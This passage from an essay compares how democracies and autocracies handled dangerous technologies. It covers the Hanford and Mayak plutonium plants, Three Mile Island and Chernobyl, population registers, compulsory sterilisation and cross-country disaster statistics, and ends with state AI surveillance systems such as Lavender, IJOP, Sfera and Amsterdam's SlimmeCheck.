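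No personalist ruler has used a nuclear weapon in war. Only the United States has, in 1945, when no other country could retaliate in kind. This record is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is far too small to rely on. North Korea has also made its weapons easier to use by passing a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system.

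## Did democracies handle the same dangerous tools better?

Democracies also made plutonium, ran reactors, kept population registers and sterilised people against their will. Comparing them with dictatorships that did the same helps separate harm caused by the type of regime from harm that would probably have happened anyway. The comparison can't show how often democracies fail, because that requires statistical studies of many more countries.

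### Hanford and Mayak

The Hanford plant in Washington state began making plutonium for American bombs in late 1944. Mayak, in the southern Urals, started doing the same for the Soviet Union in 1948. The historian Kate Brown argues in *Plutopia* that the two plants caused slow disasters of similar size. She estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity. In a Carnegie Council interview, she gave a figure of 350 million, almost four times her figure for Chernobyl. She blames both disasters on secrecy and on pressure to produce plutonium quickly.

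There is good evidence that the American plutonium plant at Hanford released radiation deliberately and hid its monitoring from local people. Used reactor fuel contains radioactive iodine, most of which decays if the fuel cools for two or three months. According to the Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, a summary of a talk by Kate Brown, Hanford and the Soviet plant at Mayak both sometimes processed fuel before then. In December 1949 Hanford did this on purpose in an experiment called the Green Run, bypassing its filters so that scientists could track the radioactive cloud. *A short history of waste management at the Hanford Site* (Gephart, 2010) describes how staff posed as Agriculture Department specialists to check local cattle for iodine, passing a radiation detector across the animals' necks.

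But Brown's totals are a poor guide to harm. Gephart estimates that Hanford released just over 140 million curies into the air and the Columbia River. About 100 million of that was argon and krypton, gases that do not build up in the body, and a form of manganese that loses half its radioactivity every 2.6 hours. He also estimates that nearly 350 million curies remain at Hanford, mostly in tanks and storage, so Brown's higher figure may include waste that was never released.

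Mayak's best-documented releases were smaller but much more dangerous. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) reports that the plant released about 2.7 million curies of radioactivity into the Techa, a small river, between 1949 and 1956. About a quarter of this was long-lived strontium and caesium, and villagers drank the water. In September 1957 a tank of waste exploded after its cooling failed, releasing 20 million curies. About 90% landed near the plant, and the wind carried the rest over an area with 270,000 inhabitants.

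The table compares doses in millisieverts (mSv). People receive about 3 mSv a year from natural sources.

| | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| Main known releases beyond the site | Over 140 million curies, mostly harmless gases or short-lived | About 2.7 million curies into the river and 2 million from the explosion, not counting gases from the chimneys |
| Dose to people near the river | 0.01–0.05 mSv a year for a typical resident, 0.5–1.3 for someone who ate a lot of fish | Averages of 35–1,700 mSv in total in villages that officials later evacuated |
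| People moved because of radiation | None | About 7,500 from the river and 10,200 after the explosion |

Some Native Americans ate far more fish from the Columbia than other heavy fish-eaters did, and may have received ten times their dose. Mayak's workers also fared worse than Hanford's. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* reports that their average doses were around 200 milligrays or more a year until 1953, which for this kind of radiation is about the same number of millisieverts.

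Hanford's most serious danger to the public was iodine, which passed from grass to cows to milk and collected in children's thyroid glands. Hanford released about 555,000 curies of it in 1945 alone. In a 1994 summary, the independent Technical Steering Panel of the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project estimated that an infant at the worst location who drank milk from a backyard cow received a thyroid dose of about 1,900 milligrays in 1945. Nobody was monitoring milk at the time. A large study later looked for thyroid disease among people who grew up nearby and found that it was no more common in those with higher doses. The CDC's *HTDS Guide* explains that any increase was probably too small to detect, but that the result does not prove there was no harm.

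Researchers did detect harm around Mayak. Preston (2024), in *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts*, followed 47,950 exposed people, of whom 3,783 had died of solid cancers. The risk of dying from these cancers rose by about 6% for every 100 milligrays of radiation. The average dose was 37 milligrays, so radiation probably caused about 80 of the deaths, though the uncertainty in the risk estimate gives a range of about 25 to 145. That total excludes leukaemia, which starts in the bone marrow. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, put the average dose to bone marrow much higher, at 210 milligrays.

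Hanford, the American plant, did much less harm to its neighbours than Mayak, partly because it stood in a desert beside a very large river. Democracy had some influence on the choice of site. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, feared that an accident near the eastern cities would bring a huge congressional investigation, even though most members of Congress didn't know the project existed. Hanford's engineers also used filters and longer cooling to cut iodine releases to 5,400 curies by 1950, although releases rose again the next year. *Plutopia forever* (Kojevnikov, 2014), a review of Brown's book, describes how Mayak's managers did not dare to interrupt production when their waste storage filled up in 1949, and put the waste in the Techa river instead. Officials began to restrict use of the river in 1951, but most of the evacuated villagers had received the bulk of their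 radiation dose before they moved.

The two governments did about equally badly on disclosure. The United States made the main Hanford documents public in 1986, after a Freedom of Information case and more than forty years after the radioactive releases began. The Soviet government confirmed the 1957 explosion in 1989. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had revealed it in 1976, and the CIA had known about it for years without telling the public.

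The United States did not compensate its victims better either. Russia passed a law in 1993 that gave benefits to people exposed by the Techa and the explosion. Hanford's neighbours had to sue the companies that ran the plant. According to Bradley's *Final Hanford Downwinder Claims Resolved or Withdrawn* (2015), their case began in 1991 and ended only in 2015. Northwest News Network's *Hanford Downwinders Case Ends After Decades in Court* (2015) reported that about 3,000 people had settled or dropped their claims by then. Taxpayers paid for the companies' defence, which cost $80 million according to one critic interviewed for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Hanford Downwinders’ Struggle for Justice*. Congress expanded a compensation programme for radiation victims in 2025, but the Arms Control Association's *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims* notes that the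 expansion left out contamination from weapons plants in Washington state.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply. About half the core melted. A thick containment building held in nearly all the dangerous material, and only about 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped. The two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose of about 0.01 mSv.

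Chernobyl's fourth reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. The operators had disabled some safety systems and were running the reactor at low power, where its design was unstable. When they inserted the control rods to shut it down, the rods' graphite tips briefly increased the reaction. The reactor had no American-style containment building. Roughly 48 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped, about 65 times as much as Hanford ever released. Thirty workers and firefighters died within months. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children, though very few of these patients had died. UN agencies and the affected countries estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would die of cancer caused by the accident, and some other estimates are much higher.

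Both countries had ignored warnings. An elected government and a free press do not guarantee that a safety warning will reach the operators who need it. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at an Ohio reactor, where operators also cut the cooling water by mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to alert its customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Soviet specialists saw the problem with the control rods during tests in Lithuania in 1983, but the designers did not fix the rods in time or make the danger clear to Chernobyl's operators.

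The difference in disclosure was much larger. Reporters were covering Three Mile Island within hours. The company played down the accident, and that same day the state's lieutenant governor publicly accused it of giving out misleading information. On the third day the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. At Chernobyl, Soviet authorities took about 36 hours to evacuate the nearly 50,000 residents of neighboring Pripyat, and in that time did not tell them how serious the danger was. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. An earlier warning would have let parents stop giving their children contaminated milk.

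Both countries then made reactors safer. A presidential commission reported on Three Mile Island within seven months and criticised the utility, the manufacturer and the regulator. The government tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. Soviet officials gave foreign experts a surprisingly frank account of Chernobyl in August 1986, but they blamed the operators far more than the design. They still changed the control rods and fuel in the other reactors of this type, none of which has had a comparable accident since.

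The United States clearly did better, mainly because American regulators required containment buildings for large power reactors. But a democracy could still run a reactor without one by exempting it from civilian rules. In October 1957, less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion, a fire broke out at Windscale in a British military reactor with no containment building. Within days, officials banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres, which probably prevented many thyroid cancers. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report secret, and the public could not read it until 1988.

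### Reactor safety in the two Germanys

East and West Germany are a closer match than the superpowers because they shared an engineering tradition until 1945. Each had a near miss. In December 1975 an electrician at the Greifswald nuclear plant in East Germany caused a short circuit, and the fire that followed cut the power to five of the reactor's six main cooling pumps. The sixth kept working, and the core did not melt. The public learned of the accident only after the Berlin Wall fell, about fourteen years later.

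In December 1987, operators at the Biblis nuclear plant in West Germany left a valve open for around fifteen hours because successive shifts failed to recognise the warning light. They then opened a second valve to try to close the first, and a little radioactive water escaped. The West German public found out a year later, from an American trade journal. A free press exposed the accident much sooner than accidents came to light in East Germany, but only after the company and the regulator had kept quiet about it.

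West Germany had a clearer advantage in that its courts could shut down a reactor, which no East German court could have done. In 1988 a federal court shut down a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, after about a year of commercial operation, because the authorities had not properly assessed the earthquake risk when they approved a change to the building's position. After reunification, the government closed the East German plant at Greifswald because bringing it up to Western standards would have cost too much.

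Neither near miss led to a disaster, so the two countries' accident records are only modest evidence that democracy made reactors safer. East Germany was also poorer and depended on Soviet designs, which explains some of the difference in equipment.

### Registers of who was Jewish and who was Japanese

Population registers helped the Nazis in some of the countries they occupied, though German punch-card censuses were probably not essential to the Holocaust. The Netherlands had excellent registers, and before the war its democratic government had recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons. In January 1941 the German occupiers ordered Jews to register, and nearly all of them did. A Dutch civil servant, Jacob Lentz, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge.

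The Nazis and their collaborators killed almost three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, about 102,000 of roughly 140,000. In France, which had not asked about religion in its national census since 1872, they killed roughly a quarter of more than 300,000. The contrast fits the idea that a government can protect people by not collecting dangerous information, but the effect is easy to exaggerate, because French officials made lists of Jews in 1940. When the Paris police tried to arrest about 27,000 Jews in July 1942, they had the names and addresses but caught only around 13,000, partly because sympathetic officials had leaked the plan.

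France differed in other ways too. Part of the country remained unoccupied until November 1942, and people could hide in remote areas or escape to Switzerland or Spain. The collaborationist government was also more willing to hand over foreign Jews than French citizens. In the Netherlands, survival rates varied widely between towns with the same kind of register, which suggests that policing and local help also mattered. The register was probably one important cause among several. Because both countries were under occupation, the comparison is between what two earlier democracies had left behind for an occupier to use.

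The United States used its census against its own residents. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order in February 1942 that let the army remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, two thirds of them American citizens. The Census Bureau quickly supplied tables of how many lived on each city block, which contained no names but helped the army find them. In March, Congress suspended the census's usual confidentiality. Documents that the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson published in 2007 show that the bureau also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people in the Washington area in August 1943.

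The Supreme Court upheld the removal in December 1944. Government lawyers had not told the judges about intelligence reports that contradicted the army's claims of a serious threat. The same day, the court also ruled that the government could not detain citizens it accepted as loyal. The army lifted the general ban on their return in January 1945, and the last camp closed in March 1946.

Wartime fear alone does not explain the policy. Hawaii had been attacked and was under martial law, yet authorities there detained fewer than 2,000 of its almost 160,000 residents of Japanese descent. Those residents made up over a third of the population, and the islands' economy could not easily run without them. On the West Coast, people of Japanese descent were a small minority, and some white farmers openly wanted them gone.

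The American government treated Japanese Americans far less brutally than the Nazis treated Jews. It did not set out to kill them, and its courts and press continued to work. But its statisticians were almost as willing as Dutch officials to use ordinary records against a minority. Legal confidentiality protected people only until Congress suspended it, whereas France had never collected the census answers in question and so could not hand them over.

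### Compulsory sterilisation

In the early twentieth century, many doctors and politicians believed that society would improve if people they considered mentally or physically unfit had no children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. American campaigners wrote a model law for states to copy, and the Nazis drew on American examples for their own law of July 1933.

| | Nazi Germany | United States | Sweden |
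|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 1934–45 | 1907 to the 1970s | 1935–75 |
| People sterilised | About 400,000 | More than 60,000 | About 63,000, of whom perhaps 27,000 were forced or pressured |
| Legal basis | National law, with special health courts | Laws in more than 30 states | National laws of 1934 and 1941 |
| How it ended | Military defeat | States gradually stopped or repealed their laws | Parliament replaced the law |
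| First payments to victims | 1980, by West Germany | 2013 law in North Carolina | 1999 |

Relative to its population, Nazi Germany sterilised people more than twice as fast as Sweden and at least fifty times as fast as the United States. But Sweden's programme lasted so long that it sterilised nearly 1% of the population, compared with about 0.6% in Germany. Many of the Swedish operations were voluntary, but officials forced or pressured about 0.4% of the population into sterilisation, which is still close to the German share.

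German health courts approved most of the sterilisation applications they heard, and American courts offered little protection either. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. Her lawyer had close ties to the institution and called no witnesses. Sterilisations rose sharply after the ruling, which the court has never formally overturned.

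Some democracies refused to adopt the policy. In 1931 the British House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against even considering a sterilisation bill, which Catholics and many Labour members opposed. Sweden was also a democracy, but opposition there was weaker and the policy had support across the main parties.

The democracies and Germany differed most in what followed sterilisation. From 1939 the Nazi regime secretly murdered more than 200,000 disabled people, many of them patients in the kinds of institution that sterilisation laws covered. No democracy with a sterilisation programme did anything comparable, even though some American doctors had publicly suggested killing such patients. Democratic institutions did little to prevent the sterilisations, but they probably helped to keep the abuse from becoming mass murder.

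### How long democracies took to correct themselves

This table counts the years from the start of each harm.

| Failure in a democracy | Stopped | Exposed | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford's iodine, from 1944 | About 10 years | 42 years | Private settlements, the last after 71 years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Within days | The same day | 2 years, through a legal settlement |
| Removal of Japanese Americans, from 1942 | 3 to 4 years | Public from the start, but the withheld evidence took about 40 years | Small payments for lost property from 1948, $20,000 each under a law passed after 46 years |
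| American sterilisation, from 1907 | More than 65 years | Public from the start | 106 years, in the first state to pay |
| Swedish sterilisation, from 1935 | 40 years | Public from the start, but a scandal only after 62 years | 64 years |

Three Mile Island was unusual because almost every democratic check was working. The accident happened at a civilian plant in peacetime, reporters could reach it, and the people at risk included middle-class voters who could sue. The Hanford plutonium plant had released tens of thousands of times as much radioactive iodine in 1945, but the public did not react because the plant's neighbours did not know about the release.

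Secrecy and emergency powers explain several of the other failures. Military secrecy protected Hanford and Windscale from scrutiny, and wartime powers opened the census files. But they don't explain the sterilisation programmes. Legislators debated those openly, mostly in peacetime, and Sweden did not even fight in the Second World War. Secrecy and emergency powers don't explain the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima either. Investigators for Japan's parliament blamed it largely on a civilian regulator that had grown too close to the companies it regulated.

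Many of the victims also had little political influence. Most sterilised Americans were poor or lived in institutions, and more than 90% of the people Sweden sterilised were women. American law barred Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens, so the older generation could not vote. Elections and newspapers are weak protection for people whom most voters dislike or never think about. Britain's elections had similarly failed to protect the people of Bengal.

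Democracies still had one advantage in these failures, because people could eventually reopen the cases without first bringing down the state. American lawyers and historians found the evidence that the government had withheld from the Supreme Court, and a Swedish newspaper forced an inquiry into sterilisation. The Soviet Union admitted to the Mayak explosion only after Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened censorship, and the Nazi programme's victims had to wait for a different government. But late correction reaches few of the people harmed. North Carolina sterilised about 7,600 people, and only about 220 qualified when the state offered compensation.

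## What do comparisons across many countries show?

Comparisons of matched pairs such as Hanford and Mayak depend on which pairs are chosen, and different pairs might have favoured the other side. Statistical studies reduce this problem by including every country with usable data. Nobody can do this for advanced AI yet, because too few governments have it. Researchers have instead compared how governments deal with floods, factory accidents, pollution and heavy industry, each of which resembles AI only in some ways.

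### Deaths from disasters and accidents

Governments can't prevent earthquakes, but they can enforce building codes and warn people about storms, so the number of deaths is some evidence of how well they prepare. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied 73 nations from 1980 to 2002. Rich nations had as many natural disasters as poor ones, but fewer of their people died. Democracies and nations with better institutions also had fewer deaths. The result for democracy fits Sen's argument about famine, but it was only borderline statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

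Politics mattered less in a larger study, Tselios and Tompkins's *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, which covered 224 countries from 1960 to 2016. They looked at whether a country had a disaster in a given year, meaning an event so bad that local people needed outside help. Income, education and population density made more difference than political factors such as federalism or the make-up of the government. However, their method compares each country with its own past, so it reveals little about countries whose political system hardly changed. They also found very weak evidence that better-governed countries had more disasters, perhaps because such countries keep better records.

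Tselios and Tompkins counted technological disasters, including explosions, chemical spills and transport accidents, separately from natural ones. Low income raised the risk of technological disasters less reliably, so a rich state can't assume its wealth will keep a dangerous technology safe.

*Do sanctions spell disaster?* (McLean and Whang, 2020) is the most direct test of whether elections make technology safer. McLean and Whang argue that economic sanctions affect industrial accidents in two opposite ways. Factories produce less, which leaves fewer chances for accidents, but companies also lose revenue and cut safety spending. A government can stop those cuts by enforcing its safety rules, and it has more reason to if voters can remove it. McLean and Whang found that damage from accidents rose under sanctions only in non-democracies.

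This evidence is useful because it concerns what governments do when safety becomes expensive. But foreign governments may impose harsher sanctions on autocracies, which could explain the extra damage. The comparison also can't separate the effect of elections from that of the newspapers and courts that usually come with them.

Elected governments can still choose weak rules. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters* found that, across 127 countries between 1981 and 2011, major industrial disasters were more likely where governments had adopted pro-market reforms, such as "business-friendly" regulation and openness to foreign capital. Some of this difference could come from new factories rather than weaker inspection. Still, the finding suggests that a country's safety record depends partly on policies that can change without a change of regime.

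### Autocracies differ widely on the environment

Differences between regimes are less clear for pollution, which does harm more slowly. Researchers compared 84 autocracies with 89 democracies on 16 measures, including emissions, waste water and protected land. The groups differed clearly on only half the measures, though democracies usually did better on those.

The researchers then separated the autocracies into monarchies, military dictatorships, states where one party dominates elections and states where the opposition has some chance of winning. After adjusting for income and other differences, they found that monarchies used less renewable energy than democracies but treated more of their wastewater. Democracies generated a larger share of their electricity from renewable sources than autocracies where the opposition has some chance of winning, but a smaller share than those where one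 party dominates. When the researchers grouped all autocracies together, these two differences cancelled out, and regime type appeared not to matter.

Democracies were most consistently ahead on commitments, such as ratifying climate agreements and submitting reports on time, but had no such consistent lead on emissions. A signed agreement that does not reduce pollution may be only a symbolic safeguard, though emissions depend on a country's industries as well as its government's sincerity. The study's main weakness is that it compares countries at roughly one point in time. It also includes few monarchies, most of them in the Middle East, so their results may owe more to oil and desert conditions than to hereditary rule.

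### Autocracies may industrialise faster

The clearest finding in favour of autocracy comes from *Regimes and Industrialization* (Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen, 2020). The paper uses about 200 years of data, with four measures of industry and an index of democracy that runs from 0 to 1.

To show the size of the effect, they imagined two similar countries with no history of democracy. One becomes about as democratic as Britain was in the 1950s and stays that way for ten years, while the other remains a harsh autocracy. The table shows how far ahead the autocracy would be fifteen years after the change. The energy figure comes from applying the same arithmetic to their published estimate.

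| Measure | Countries | Years | Autocracy's estimated lead | Result after adjusting for earlier levels of industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 92 | 1852–1993 | 49% more | No longer clear |
| Energy use | 175 | 1816–2012 | More than twice as much | Still clear |
| Iron and steel | 181 | 1816–2012 | 24% more, but possibly chance | Clear |
| Manufacturing | 153 | 1960–2017 | About 3 percentage points more of GDP | Still clear |

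The energy figure seems too large to be the effect of ten years of elections alone, so something else about these countries probably explains part of it. The general pattern is harder to dismiss. Three of the four results remained clear when the researchers left out countries with a socialist legal tradition, so the pattern doesn't depend on the Soviet Union and China.

Gerring and colleagues suggest several reasons. Autocrats rely on a small group of supporters, whom they can reward with cheap loans and protection from imports. They also have more to fear from losing a war, so they have more reason to build railways and steelworks, which help an army. Prussia's double-track lines let it assemble an army corps three to seven times faster than France in the war of 1870. Autocrats can also use force against people who object, for instance by seizing farmland for a factory without years of court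 cases.

Some of these reasons could apply to AI, which needs large data centres and a lot of electricity. An autocracy might build the data centres and power supply faster. But speed is only one part of competence, and the measures don't show whether the factories were safe or useful. Steel output figures, for example, can include bad steel, which communes made in large quantities during the Great Leap Forward. Gerring and colleagues don't claim that incomes grow faster in autocracies. They also tested whether party-led autocracies industrialise faster than personalist ones, but the results were too unstable to support a conclusion.

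### Why wealth makes the comparison difficult

Democracies are richer on average, and rich countries can afford stronger buildings, better hospitals and more inspectors. In a simple comparison of death rates, the effects of wealth would therefore look like effects of democracy, so researchers usually compare countries with similar incomes.

Holding income constant can also hide part of democracy's effect. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) found in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. If so, democracy saves some lives by making countries richer, and a study that holds income constant will leave those lives out. Gerring and colleagues ran their analysis both with and without income and got fairly similar results, which makes their finding more believable. The growth finding is disputed, and economists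 who looked only at this century have found that more democratic countries grew more slowly.

Countries also differ in ways that nobody has measured well, including their history and culture. Comparing a country before and after a change of regime removes the differences that stay fixed. But countries often change regime during a war or an economic crisis, and these may themselves affect accidents and industry. Acemoglu and colleagues add that democracy indices contain errors, so a country's score can change when its institutions have not.

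### Checking a dictator's figures from space

Most of these studies depend on numbers that governments supply, and autocracies can falsify them more freely. The Soviet state executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results, as the Becker Friedman Institute notes in its summary of research by the economist Luis Martinez.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) measures the exaggeration using satellite records of how brightly each country shines at night. As an economy grows, people light more streets, shops and factories, and a government can't easily fake this. Economists had already used lights to improve poor statistics. According to a VoxEU article, the lights suggested that the Democratic Republic of Congo's economy was growing by 2.4% a year when official estimates had it shrinking by 2.6%. Official figures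 can therefore be too low as well as too high, and weak statistical offices make mistakes without anyone lying.

Martinez looked at how much official GDP rises when a country's lights grow brighter by a given amount. This increase should be the same under every type of regime if governments report honestly and economies use light in similar ways, but it was larger in autocracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so one whose economy really grew by 4% would typically report 5.4%.

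The gap remained after Martinez adjusted for many differences, such as in industry, that might make economic growth produce less light in autocracies. The timing is even better evidence of dishonesty. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), he reported that the gap was wider when growth was low, before elections and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid. Officials have more reason to exaggerate growth at those times, whereas a country's mix of industries would not change because an election was near.

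Blattman and colleagues found that autocracies with some constraints on the leader grew almost as fast as democracies, at 2.31% a year compared with 2.4%. If those autocracies overstated their growth by 35%, their true rate was about 1.7%, well below that of democracies. This correction is rough because constrained autocracies may exaggerate less than others and the satellite data cover only the later part of the period. Still, it weakens the case that a government without free elections can be just as competent.

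Misreporting probably affects disaster statistics too. China kept the death toll from the Banqiao dam secret for thirty years, so no study in that time could have included the official figure. If autocracies hide more deaths than democracies do, democracies' true advantage is larger than Kahn measured. *Government repression and the death toll from natural disasters* found that the most and the least repressive countries both lost fewer people than those in between. One proposed explanation is that very repressive governments expect no foreign help and so prepare better. Another possibility is that they are better at hiding deaths.

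Democracies also overstate their growth. Chan and co-authors applied the night-light method to them and found that overstating growth by around 1% tended to come before a 0.5% rise in support for the governing party. Elections give leaders a reason to mislead the public, and whether they succeed depends on who can check the figures.

### Which part of democracy matters?

When a country becomes a democracy, it often gains elections, a freer press, a stronger parliament and more independent courts within a few years. A study that gives each country one score for democracy can't be used to separate their effects. This matters for AI because a government that already holds elections would want to know what else it needs to manage AI well.

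Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2024), in *Drilling Down*, tested measures of different institutions against one another to see which best explained economic growth. Freedom of expression, freedom of association and a legislature that can restrain the executive explained it best. A 2023 version of the study listed clean elections instead of freedom of association. Courts were not on either list.

The change between versions is a reason to put little weight on the exact ranking. These institutions tend to improve and decline together, so a small change in method can change which ones appear to matter. The absence of courts from the results doesn't show that they are unimportant, since a court that shuts down an unsafe reactor may do little for growth.

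Growth is also a different outcome from safety. It seems plausible that free expression would help a government learn about a dangerous machine, and that a legislature could force the government to act, but these results don't test either idea. McLean and Whang's results don't test them either, because they fit an explanation based on elections but don't rule out one based on reporters.

### What an average says about one government

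Even an accurate group average can be a poor predictor for individual countries. Suppose the average democracy were safer than the average autocracy by half a standard deviation, and safety within each group followed a bell curve with the same spread. A randomly chosen autocracy would then be safer than a randomly chosen democracy about 36% of the time.

Economic growth varies vastly among autocracies, according to Knutsen's *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (2018), which uses data from more than 180 states. In a shorter article, *Playing the long game*, he argues that democracies grow more steadily and avoid the economic disasters often seen in autocracies. For a technology that could cause a catastrophe, avoiding disasters may matter more than average performance, because a state that usually does well but occasionally fails terribly could be more dangerous than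 one that is always mediocre.

If we knew only a government's regime type, we could reasonably expect somewhat fewer accidental deaths under a democracy and somewhat faster construction under an autocracy. We should be ready to abandon that guess once we know who inspects the technology and who can stop it.

The averages may also fit advanced AI poorly. Governments have dealt with floods and factory fires many times and can learn from each one, but the first serious accident with a new technology may come before anyone has written useful rules. The few states able to build the most advanced AI are unusually large and powerful, so they are not typical of either group. Kahn's figures cover only deaths from natural disasters, so they leave out foreigners whom a government kills in war.

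A country's institutions can also change faster than the statistics used to measure them. In the main index that Gerring and colleagues use, past years of democracy lose only 1% of their weight each year. A country that dismantled its checks on power last year, after a century of democracy, would still score much like an established democracy.

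## Do the AI systems that states use on people differ by type of regime?

Governments already use AI to watch and sort people, so researchers can compare those systems directly instead of relying on floods and factory accidents, which are only rough stand-ins for AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, examines one system in each of six countries. The researchers concluded that the features that enable authoritarian practices did not divide cleanly by type of regime, although they had expected them to differ significantly. Their findings show more of a divide than that conclusion suggests.

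### Six systems in six countries

Flock Safety, an American company, has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities and sells to police, businesses and neighbourhood associations. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans that scan faces in real time to find suspects. Amsterdam's welfare department built SlimmeCheck ("smart check") to pick out benefit applications worth investigating. The Israeli army used Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza and recommend them as targets. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, to look for supposed security threats. Sfera lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces, and police have used it to find protesters.

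The researchers followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, links to other databases, testing, launch, outside oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. They used public documents, audits and investigative reporting, and noted any feature that supported one of six characteristics of authoritarian rule.

| Characteristic | Flock (US) | Vans (UK) | SlimmeCheck (Netherlands) | Lavender (Israel) | IJOP (China) | Sfera (Russia) |
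|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Democracy | Democracy | Democracy | Democracy | Autocracy | Autocracy |
| Coercive capacity: more power to use force or threats | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability erosion: weaker oversight | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Symbolic safeguards: rules that nobody enforces | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Information control, including invasive surveillance | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
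| Anticipatory repression: acting against people in advance | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Boundary control: singling out minorities or other groups | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

Some of the worst failures were in democracies. The Israeli army's Lavender system had a 10% margin of error in identifying militants, and relied partly on vague signs such as changing phones or addresses every few months, which people often do in a war. The army said that its analysts checked each target against international law, but investigative reporters found that they spent only 20 seconds on a target, just to confirm that he was male.

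Flock's safeguards were also weak. Police have to log a reason for each search of its data, but they often write something too vague to audit. Informal sharing between private customers, local police and federal agencies has let the federal agencies get around state laws that restrict access. The system has no central authority, and responsibility is spread so widely that it is hard to say who should stop an abuse. Flock cannot detect abuses either.

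The authorities introduced Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial recognition system, as a convenience for passengers. By 2022 they had used it to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Police also arrested former protesters before major holidays, when no protest was planned. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data restricts how organisations handle such data, but exempts police and intelligence agencies.

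The systems in the table differ by regime more than the researchers' conclusion suggests. The researchers recorded information control and anticipatory repression only in the two autocracies, and symbolic safeguards only in democracies. If two of the six systems shared a characteristic by chance, the probability that they would be the two autocratic ones is one in fifteen. This happened with both information control and anticipatory repression, but these two matches are weak evidence because they rest partly on the same facts about IJOP and Sfera.

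The entries also depend on judgement. Invasive surveillance counts as information control, so Flock's cameras could reasonably have a "yes" there too. The researchers cite campaigners who reported that American police had used Flock's network to watch protesters and activists. IJOP has no entry for weaker accountability, but the researchers found little information about its oversight. A blank can mean that a government hid a problem or that it had no oversight to weaken.

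### How IJOP works

Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau developed IJOP with private companies after a security crisis and presented it as a way to keep people safe. The system collects biometric, medical, location, utility and digital communications data on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. It also uses ordinary administrative records, including a database of second-hand cars. Officials can add reports that someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission. Some of the cameras that supply the system run software designed to recognise Uyghur faces.

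AI does most of the surveillance in IJOP, but investigators found that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determined whom to detain. Some of the warning signs were arbitrary, such as a person's emotions or changes in facial expression and even skin pores. Like Iran's Nazer app, IJOP shows that a repressive system can do a lot of harm without sophisticated reasoning.

Chinese authorities piloted the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) but never disclosed the results. They have since used it to target Uyghurs for detention and re-education camps, and they are still expanding it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how contested algorithms come to be abandoned, includes the use of facial recognition to track Uyghurs among its cases. The UN human rights office published an assessment raising concerns about this use, but that did not stop the system.

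Better testing would probably not have stopped the targeting of Uyghurs either, because that was part of the software's purpose. An audit might find that the software confuses two people, but more accurate information could make the persecution more efficient, as with the Nazi deportations.

### How Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck and then dropped it

Amsterdam's officials had much better intentions. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how they began designing an algorithm called SlimmeCheck in 2019. Caseworkers were sending some benefit applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped SlimmeCheck would flag fewer people but find more of the faulty applications. Officials expected to save €2.4 million a year and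 spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

SlimmeCheck learned from about 3,400 past investigations and gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as assets and previous benefits. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an outside audit for which the city released code and test results, found that none of the 15 explicitly recorded gender, ethnicity or other protected traits. It is therefore misleading that *From Democracies to Autocracies* lists "encoding of protected group characteristics" among the model's faults. The other fault it lists, biased training data, is a better explanation, because a model can learn past caseworkers' prejudices from details that correlate with nationality.

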